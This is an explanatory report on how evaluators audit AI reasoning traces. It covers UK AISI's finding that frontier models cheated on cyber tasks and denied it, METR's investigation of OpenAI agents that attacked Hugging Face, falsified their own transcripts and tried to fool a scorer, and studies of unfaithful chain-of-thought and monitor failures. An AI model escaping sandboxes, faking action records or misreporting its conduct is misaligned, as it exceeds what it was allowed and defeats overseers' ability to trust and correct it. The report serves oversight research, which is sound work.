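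The institute defines cheating as an action that goes outside the task's scope or breaks its explicit rules to reach a goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. Cheating in this sense need not involve an intention to deceive. None of the prompts specifically told the models to cheat.

An AI auditor read each model's reasoning and actions and labelled both whole runs and individual actions. UK AISI revised the auditor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheats that people had already identified. Staff also manually review transcripts for all capability results the institute publishes. To the best of the institute's knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

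Each model was tested in 475 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The intervals are calculated from these rates, assuming the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
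| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of neighbouring models could easily be due to chance. Repeated runs on the same task are likely to give similar results, which would make the true intervals wider.

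UK AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. It suspects that training methods, including alignment training, matter a great deal. OpenAI's three models together cheated in 12.7% of runs and Anthropic's two in 8.4%, which is consistent with that view, but five models from two developers are too few to establish the cause. The Decoder reports that the OpenAI models cheated mostly by searching the internet and attacking systems outside the task, while the Claude models got around their sandbox restrictions.

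UK AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the auditor may have missed some attempts to cheat. The rates are lower bounds only if misses outnumber false alarms, which the institute's work on reducing false alarms makes more likely. It may also have underestimated the misses, because its test cases were cheats that people had been able to find.

One incident was detected without the auditor. UK AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model kept trying to cheat. It set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The institute says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

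### When the trace does not mention the act

UK AISI could examine how models reasoned about cheating in only three of the five models, because it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning trace in 87% of its cheating cases. It uses adaptive reasoning, in which the model itself sets how much reasoning it writes for each action, which can be none. GPT-5.6 Sol's trace was missing less often, but its reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

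An auditor that relied on the reasoning attached to the act of cheating could therefore have caught at most 13% of Opus 4.7's cases and 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It might catch a few more by also reading the reasoning from earlier in the run.

Several explanations are possible. Many forbidden shortcuts, such as searching the internet for a solution, are easy enough to take without written reasoning. The model may also not have recognised that the action broke the rules, or it may have learned to leave such thoughts out. UK AISI's results do not separate these explanations, though a lack of awareness cannot account for every case, because in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol once questioned whether using a particular interface would break the rules, then chose a different prohibited action.

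UK AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Even when they reported an action that met UK AISI's definition of cheating, they often called it permitted. UK AISI says some of this may have been genuine misunderstanding. A denial from these models is very weak evidence that they did not cheat, though a confession can give an evaluator something to investigate.

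### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved. OpenAI had found incidents by monitoring internal use and had told METR about them, so METR thought OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, and warned that it might worry more about a later model with fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

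This view looks too optimistic in light of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published two months later. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. On June 26, the day METR published its evaluation, one of them gained administrator access to an internal software repository. An outage caused by the agents' traffic led to a security investigation in early July, but the agents were soon communicating again.

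The new report covered an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents between July 7 and 13. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 5% of the agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

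Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents read the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, tampering with records or helping other agents. They explained what they found and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the top-rated passages and random samples, then wrote up the results. The investigators checked selected passages themselves. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free, and produced well over a thousand pages.

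The investigators' findings depended on which transcripts they received. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the investigators sampled messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. With this set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had posted them, and almost all of the rest to a likely author. The larger set also revealed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

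### What the traces suggested about the agents' aim

The investigators came to think that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, although The Decoder described the attack as an attempt to steal a benchmark solution. An analysis agent examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%.

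The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and the two motives are hard to separate. An agent might want another agent's run either to copy its answer or to see how the scorer had judged it. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

Other evidence supports the investigators' account. Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks, so they did not need to steal them. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. It would be hard to understand from their actions alone why agents that already had the right answers spent days trying to get around the scorer, but their traces and messages show the false belief that led them to do so.

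The traces are also evidence that the agents did not think the attack was part of the test. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Some hesitated on ethical grounds, and at least one declined to take part, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried to.

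The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but the search found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. The investigators are cautious about this negative result because the search could have missed a few serious examples.

The investigators are less confident about the whole incident than they would be about a simpler one that people could read for themselves. Their analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the transcripts but had also taken part in the attack, so a small share of them were its own. The investigators caught no deliberate deception, but they are not sure they would have noticed it. They think a careful human reader with enough time would have avoided most of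 the errors, though no such reader could have covered this much material.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigators stand by their findings but admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders.

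### Checking actions against the trace

An agent's wording can mislead an auditor that can also see the agent's actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that AI judges passed many more failed runs when the researchers rewrote the agent's reasoning and left its actions unchanged. The Hugging Face investigators had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not clearly identify this as deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

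An auditor is less exposed to this if it establishes what the agent did before reading the agent's explanation. This requires a sound record of actions, but the agents in the July incident had learned to falsify that record. They found ways to make a transcript show a false result for a command, and later to run a different command from the one shown. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained clear evidence of this. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases.

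The traces were useful here too, because the agents discussed their experiments openly in them. A search for attempts to manipulate the chain of thought found none. The investigators are not sure why the agents seemed to assume that the scorer would ignore their reasoning, but one possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries not to train on it. However, an earlier search for deception had missed the falsified commands, and the later search designed to find them still overlooked some.

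An evaluator therefore needs both the trace, which helps explain what an agent was trying to do, and a separate record of what it did. The agent must not be able to alter that record, so it could come from network logs kept outside the sandbox.

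## Checking the individual steps of mathematical reasoning

An auditor can also check whether a model's written reasoning supports its answer when nobody suspects the model of cheating. Suppose a shop buys 8 boxes of 24 pens, throws away 12 broken ones and packs the rest in bags of 6. A model has to work out the number of bags, and it writes:

1. 8 × 24 = 168.
2. 168 + 12 = 180.
3. 180 / 6 = 30.

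The answer is right, but the first two steps are wrong. Eight times 24 is 192, and the model should have subtracted the broken pens instead of adding them. The first error lowers the total by 24 and the second raises it by 24, so they cancel. An evaluator who only compares the answer with a key will miss both errors. Checking the arithmetic would catch the first error but not the second, because 168 + 12 is 180. To catch the second, the auditor has to compare the step with the problem.

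When a model reaches the right answer through bad steps, the answer is poor evidence that it could solve the same problem with other numbers. The bad steps don't prove that it couldn't, since it may have worked out the answer internally and written something else. Checking the steps doesn't show whether it did, which is a question of faithfulness.

### School problems that a program can check

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often right answers come with wrong steps. It used iGSM, a set of synthetic school-maths problems whose generator records which quantities depend on which others. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The problem also mentions walruses, which are irrelevant.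 The question is how many organs the marsh contains. A model has to work out that the marsh has 21 manatees, each with 18 ilea and 21 glands, or 39 organs, and then multiply 21 by 39. To keep the numbers small, iGSM keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 39 becomes 16 and the answer is 14.

The model's trace defines one quantity per sentence, and a program checks the trace against the generator's record. The program confirms that the trace defines every name before using it, that each step uses the inputs the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity asked for. A step that used the number of manatees instead of the number of glands would fail, even though both are 21.

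The researchers trained small language models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems that need up to 15 operations. Every training problem came with a valid trace with no unnecessary steps. The researchers then tested the main model on 4,096 new problems at each difficulty level, including levels harder than any in training.

| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share |
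|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 21 | 3,185 | 397 | 12.5% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 | 21.4% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

None of the 750 invalid traces at the hardest level failed because of bad arithmetic. Just under half had faults of form, such as a symbol that the model never defined. The other 384 had no such faults and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, as with the step that added the broken pens.

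In 377 of those 384 traces, a step used the wrong inputs. The answer was usually still right by coincidence. In 234 traces, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or gave the same result, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. In only 20 traces, a wrong value carried through to the answer and still gave the right result. In one of these, the model calculated that a national park had 15 animals instead of 6. The next quantity was 5 more than the number of animals, and the answer was 9 times the difference between the two, so the error cancelled out.

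Coincidences of this kind are much more likely in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics. Quantities have only 23 possible values, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so about 15% of the answers are 0. The 31.6% is therefore not an estimate for frontier models, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating to them. Their models also did worse on hard problems than the original iGSM models. They produced a right answer with a valid trace on 39.7% of problems with 23 operations, compared with the 76.8% reported by Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM. There is better evidence for the trend than for the exact percentage. The share of invalid traces rose with each increase in difficulty beyond the training range, and training for twice as long only reduced it from 32% to 29% at the hardest level.

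The program also misses some errors because it does not check how a step combines its inputs. At 20 operations, it passed 132 traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 124 of them, the model had read the right quantities but multiplied the wrong pairs.

### Training on damaged traces

The researchers also trained models on traces that belonged to other problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, yet they answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. A model trained to answer with no trace scored 88%. Most of the test problems were short enough to solve without a written trace. On problems with 15 operations, the two scored 20% and 25%, not far above the 15% that a model could get by always answering 0. The borrowed traces did not help, so the result mainly confirms that a trace can be uninformative when the task does not require one. It is not strong evidence that the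 content of a trace doesn't matter in general.

The researchers scrambled the words in the opening sentences of each training trace. A model trained with 30% of the sentences scrambled scored 75% at 15 operations, three times as much as the model without traces, although none of its own traces passed the checker. With 10% scrambled, the model did about as well as the one trained on clean traces, even on the hardest problems. A trace can thus help a model without being a valid derivation. However, these traces were far from meaningless, because the scrambled sentences still contained the names and numbers and the later sentences were unchanged.

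The absence of unnecessary calculations is also weak evidence of good reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that their models rarely calculated anything the question did not need, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues compared a model trained on traces without unnecessary calculations with one trained on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, 99.9% of the first model's traces contained no unnecessary quantities, compared with only 40% of the second model's. When they changed the question but left the rest of the problem alone, the first model sometimes calculated quantities that only the old question had needed. This happened in at most 10% of its correct answers, so the test weakens the case for planning but does not refute it.

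### Checking steps without a program

Most mathematical reasoning is written in ordinary language and has no generator's record of what each step should use. One solution is to train a model, called a process reward model, to score each step. Puduppully and colleagues recount the early history of this approach. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had people label the errors in solutions to school-maths problems. Models trained only on final answers gave about as many wrong answers as models trained on step labels, but they reached more of their right answers through wrong steps. Lightman and colleagues later made a similar point about harder competition problems.

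To locate an error, the evaluator sets a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which uses a threshold of 0.5, found that a scorer trained on automatically generated labels was very bad at locating errors, so the method still depends on expensive human labels. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a deeper problem, which is that these scorers measure whether a step could lead to a right answer rather than whether the step is true. Such a scorer might well give a high score to adding the broken pens, because the answer comes out right after that step.

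Another option is to give a general model a rubric and ask it for the first false step. The rubric has to define what counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) does not count an abandoned idea, but it does count a false statement made while trying that idea. It accepts a plausible step without a full justification, whereas Pandit and colleagues mark such a step wrong. Asking a model for a general impression of quality seems to work poorly. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) found that one AI judge's scores had almost no correlation with human ratings on four sets of problems, though the paper was promoting a rival measure.

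The auditor can also be an agent that uses outside tools. *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents one for traces that run to tens of thousands of tokens. The agent first splits the trace at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of approach. It then reads the parts in order, keeping a compressed memory of the earlier ones, and recomputes doubtful steps with the tools.

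The researchers tested the system by having GPT-5.4 plant errors in clean traces. They then reviewed the results by hand and kept 130 examples. In one example, a model has to find the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. GPT-5.4 changed the value of an integral from 1/8 to 1/4, which a tool can check immediately by recomputing the integral. It also misquoted a formula later in the trace, but the trace still ends with the right answer, 1/4.

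*ReasoningLens* achieved an F1 score of 82.3 out of 100 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of five models. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of errors that are caught. It caught 86% of formal errors, such as bad arithmetic, but only 48% of logical ones. The overall score also covers unsafe content and needless repetition, which are easier to spot and have little to do with whether the mathematics is right. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison without the tools, so it is unclear how much the recomputation helped. Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make naturally.

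Some researchers translate individual steps into a formal language that a program can verify. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *FaithSieve* with Lean, a proof assistant, and explain two ways it can mislead. If a proof goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, Lean may find its own proof that *a* implies *c* and miss a mistake about *b*. The translation may also drop a condition or reverse an implication, so that Lean verifies a different claim from the one in the original proof. *FaithSieve* therefore breaks the proof into small steps and uses Lean's result only if another check finds that the translation kept the original meaning. That check relies on a language model, so the method still depends partly on fallible judgement.

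### How well auditors find the first error

Benchmarks usually require an auditor to find only the first error. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, explains that it is hard to say whether a step that relies on an earlier mistake is wrong in itself. The best-known benchmark, ProcessBench, contains 3,400 solutions to problems from primary-school to olympiad level, according to *NCV* (2025). It measures the share of flawed solutions in which the auditor identifies the first wrong step and the share of sound solutions that the auditor passes. The score is the harmonic mean of these two rates, so an auditor that passes every solution scores zero.

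Pandit and colleagues showed that good results on ProcessBench could be misleading. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, most of them open-ended. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading step scorer, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on these solutions. GPT-5 did best, scoring 69.7 when asked for the first error and 75.7 when asked to judge every step. Weaker models marked almost every step as correct.

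An auditor has to understand the mathematics to check each step, whereas even a weak auditor can recognise an admission of cheating. However, Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally better at judging steps than at writing correct ones. Letting the auditor think for longer also improved its judgements, but taking a majority vote among many quick judgements did not help.

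More recent figures are higher, though on different problems. GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 72.3% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, meaning that it either named the first wrong step or correctly passed a sound proof. *FaithSieve* raised this to 81.4%, and from 75.0% to 84.5% on 200 university-level proofs. Finding the first error is harder than judging steps in general, and this is also true outside mathematics. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, the best model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time.

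The results also depend on whether the auditor knows the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues had three frontier models each write numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions, 237 in all. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. Only two of these 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the other 22, the model made the mistake in a side remark or while exploring, repaired it, or made a slip that did not affect the result.

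Eight auditors then looked for the first false step. On average, they identified it in 26% of flawed solutions when they were not given the answer and 38% when they were. Having the answer raised recall by 30 percentage points when the solution's conclusion was wrong, but brought no measurable improvement when the conclusion was right. The auditors were apparently checking the conclusion more than the argument.

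A second experiment supports this. The researchers told seven of the auditors that a flawed solution's wrong answer was the known correct one, and the share of solutions flagged fell by 66 percentage points. Even when an auditor had found the exact error without being given an answer, it now passed the solution 55% of the time. Evaluators could mislead an auditor this way by accident, since 16 of the 99 questions that the researchers examined closely had faulty reference answers. CAISI's practice of telling reviewers the intended solution therefore carries a risk as well as a benefit. An evaluator can reduce the risk by also running the auditor without the intended solution.

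The low figures for locating the exact error are partly due to disagreement about where an error begins. In a pilot, pairs of human annotators chose the same step only 43% of the time. Telling whether a solution contains any error is easier. Without seeing the answer, Anthropic's Fable 5, the strongest auditor in the study, flagged 73% of flawed solutions and only 4% of sound ones.

### False alarms in long traces

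An auditor that rarely misjudges a single step can still raise false alarms on most long traces. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of sound steps and its errors are independent. The probability that it flags at least one step in a sound trace of *n* steps is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 10% for 10 steps, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. To keep this probability at 5% for 200 steps, the auditor could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 3,900.

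In practice, an auditor's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it misreads a definition, it may flag every step that uses that definition. The average would still be two false flags per 200-step trace, but the flags would be concentrated in fewer traces, so fewer than 87% of sound traces would have at least one.

Yeadon and colleagues saw the effect in mostly short solutions. They showed the auditor one step at a time and counted a solution as flagged if the auditor flagged any step. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of sound solutions and Fable 5 about 3%. If those solutions had around ten steps, Fable 5's rate was about 0.34% per step. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would flag about half of sound solutions with 200 steps.

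Reading the whole trace at once avoids this build-up, but the auditor may then skim over a real error. Checking flagged steps a second time is often a better compromise. If the second check independently clears 99% of false flags, the chance of a false alarm on a 200-step trace falls from 87% to 2%, though recall also drops somewhat. *FaithSieve* takes a similar approach. It rates every small step for suspicion, then runs its compute-heavy checks on the earliest suspicious step and a few before it. Checking selectively also saves compute, because the number of checks otherwise grows in proportion to the length of the trace, as *VeryTrace* (2026) notes of its own step-by-step method.

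Yeadon et al. and Pandit et al. tested solutions that models had written out neatly in steps, but raw traces are full of guesses and false starts. An auditor could correctly flag dozens of false statements that the model later corrected, while evaluators usually need to know whether the final answer depends on any of them.

### Should anyone read these tokens as reasoning?

In a 2026 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should stop treating intermediate tokens as reasoning or thought. Three of them also worked on *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Puduppully and colleagues summarise the evidence for this view as showing that text can help a model for reasons unrelated to its apparent meaning. In one experiment, models on a synthetic task did nearly as well with repeated filler tokens as with a chain of thought. In another, worked examples with wrong steps helped a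 model almost as much as correct ones, provided the steps were relevant and in a sensible order. Models trained to solve mazes found correct routes while writing invalid traces, and kept much of the benefit of training even when their training traces were unrelated to the maze.

Defenders of monitoring reply that a trace can be useful evidence without being a valid proof, just as a chemist's notebook with an arithmetic slip still shows which chemicals she used. They also point to tasks that a model cannot do without written reasoning. The filler result does not extend to these tasks, since filler did not reproduce what a step-by-step chain of thought can do. In iGSM, too, the models with borrowed traces failed once the problems became long. Puduppully and colleagues accept that this fits the defenders' view and do not dispute that monitoring can be useful, but they add that a trace the model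 needs can still contain a wrong derivation.

Their own results partly support the defenders. On the hardest problems, 94% of valid traces ended in a right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones, so checking a trace helps considerably in judging whether to trust the answer. However, a right answer and a plausible trace are not enough to infer that the reasoning is sound.

The objection is therefore strongest when a reader treats the trace as a direct account of what the model was thinking. Puduppully and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example of interpreting traces after the fact. The objection only slightly weakens the investigation's findings about what the agents did, because the investigators could check many of them against recorded actions. It applies more to the findings about what the agents wanted, which logs don't record.

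## Experiments on whether a trace mentions a planted hint

Researchers can plant a hint in a question to test whether a model's trace leaves out something that affected its answer. They first ask a multiple-choice question without the hint and record the model's answer. They then ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

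Suppose a model picks B on a chemistry question. When researchers add a line to the prompt saying that a Stanford professor favours C, the model picks C. Its trace is a long analysis of the reaction, ending with C as the best fit, with no mention of the professor. The hint was the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably caused the switch. An auditor who read only the trace would think the model had chosen C for chemical reasons.

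The score is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the trace mentions the hint. If a trace omits the hint, that is evidence that the trace is unfaithful, but not proof, because the model might have switched anyway. Suppose a model changes its answer on 6% of questions when asked twice without a hint, and a third of those changes happen to land on the hinted option. Chance then produces a switch to that option on 2% of questions. If the model switches to the hinted option on 20% of questions overall, about a tenth of those switches would have happened without the hint, and a trace that omits it in those cases is accurate. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. It also hints only at wrong answers, on questions that the model gets right without the hint.

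Mentioning the hint is weaker evidence of a faithful trace than omitting it is of an unfaithful one. A model can mention a hint but deny its influence, as did the model that read the answer file and then claimed to have calculated 42 itself. Even when a model admits that the hint influenced it, the admission covers only the influence that the researchers planted, and others may also have affected the answer.

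Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also object to calling a trace unfaithful because it omits the hint. They argue that a written explanation has to compress a great deal of parallel computation, so it can be incomplete, leaving out one cause, and still be accurate about the others. As evidence, they sampled many traces per question with the professor hint. The chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for two Llama models. The 90% figure is weaker support than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of traces would also reach about 90% in 16 attempts, and an auditor usually has only one trace to read.

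### From Turpin to Chen

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which studied language models prompted to reason step by step. Some prompts attributed an answer to an expert, and others included worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, these features systematically changed the models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the traces did not mention them. According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, this showed that the question did not affect the answer through the trace alone. If it had, a feature that never appeared in the trace should not have changed the answer.

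Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science. They tried six kinds of hint:

- an opinion from someone the model might defer to
- a claim that the model had given this answer before
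- a visual pattern that marked the answer
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- grading code that revealed the expected answer
- an answer that someone had supposedly obtained without authorisation

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that didn't mention the hint tended to be longer than those that did, which suggests the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off.

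Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking. Reinforcement learning made the models use the hints more often, yet they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This result is worse for auditors than that of the main experiment, because training had strengthened the behavior the models left out. OpenAI, by contrast, found that its coding models openly admitted to reward hacking. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can pick a marked option without planning, whereas tampering with a test program takes several steps.

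Models do not seem to be more open about hints on harder questions. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, combined a hint test with a measure of how much of the needed reasoning a trace contains. Scores were lowest on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest of the three question sets. Although models have more need of written reasoning on hard questions, copying a hinted letter takes no more work on them than on easy ones.

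### Results on newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, excluding the visual-pattern hint, which rarely changed an answer. An AI judge found that the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation.

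| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models most often mentioned the hints that involved breaking rules, which helps an auditor looking for cheating. However, Young's hints were blatant, and the last one included an explicit instruction to use the information.

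In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model all contributed to the difference. A model's acknowledgement rate can therefore vary with how it is measured, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

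The measured rate also depends on the judging method. Young's main judge checked whether the trace presented the answer as depending on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match, leaving only unclear cases to a panel of AI judges. It put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, the main judge gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%, apparently because many traces mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as the reason for the answer.

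Signs of the hint still appeared far more often in traces than in final answers. A rough keyword search found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

In these experiments the hint is part of the question, but an agent often gets information through its tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested both cases on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. Each test included information about which side the user favoured on some issue, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. This information appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. Among the answers that followed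 the preference, the researchers counted those whose trace included a statement that the model would tailor its answer. A passing mention of the preference did not count.

All 15 models stated this less often when the information came through a tool or when they had to infer it. The gap between the user-message and tool conditions ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. When GPT-5.6-Luna acted as the auditor, access to the trace measurably improved its detection only if the preference was in the user's message.

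In some of the traces that don't mention the hint, the hint may not have influenced the answer. Answers matched the user's preference in only 43–58% of the cases counted, and a model choosing between two sides will sometimes pick the preferred one by chance. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without the information, which reduces but does not remove the problem. If models ignored tool results more often, that alone could produce part of the gap.

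### Hints that a model cannot use without writing

A model can follow the hint "The answer is C" without writing anything down. If the model instead had to do a long calculation to get the answer from the hint, much of the calculation would appear in the trace. The low rates at which traces mention hints may therefore not carry over to misconduct that requires long reasoning.

METR made this argument in August 2025 and supported it with an experiment. It gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer, then checked whether an auditor could detect that a model had used a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for the auditor to tell, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). The experiment measured monitorability, which most audits need, rather than faithfulness.

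A later test only partly supports METR's argument. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which airline to book. They recorded each model's usual choice and then added a detail that counted against it, for example that the airline's parent company had underpaid its staff. When a model switched, an auditor based on GPT-5 read the trace and judged whether the detail had contributed to the switch.

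In another version, the model had to infer the detail from a chain of facts. In a simplified example, an airline operates under licence from a second company, which contracts its ground handling to a third, which had been fined for withholding overtime pay. The real chains were longer, and their links were scattered through the prompt. The researchers checked that the models could connect the airline to the fine with written reasoning but not without it. For most models, this required a chain of six links, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 it required 15.

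The auditor caught 12% of the switches when the prompt stated the detail plainly and 51% when the model had to work it out. Needing to work the detail out in writing made the switches easier to catch, but the auditor still missed about half of them, even though it was told exactly which detail to look for.

The result probably differs from METR's because of the tasks. METR's models could not answer without the clue. In the airline task, a model had to write out its reasoning to discover the fine, but after tracing the links it could be swayed by the fine and still justify its choice by the price. The auditor also received only summarised traces for the three Claude models, so it may have missed more.

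For comparison, Duzan and Stickland also told the models directly to act on the detail and hide that they had done so. Across four kinds of task, the auditor then caught 60–94% of the changes in behaviour, because the models tended to repeat the instruction in their traces. When the detail was only mentioned casually, detection was 41–46 points lower on two of the tasks and 11 points lower on a third. An auditor that does well on models told to hide something may therefore do much worse on models that have had no such instruction. On the everyday choices, detection fell by about two thirds, to 5%, when the model was given a well-meant instruction to concentrate on practical factors such as price, although the detail still influenced the choice.

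### Changing the trace to see whether the answer changes

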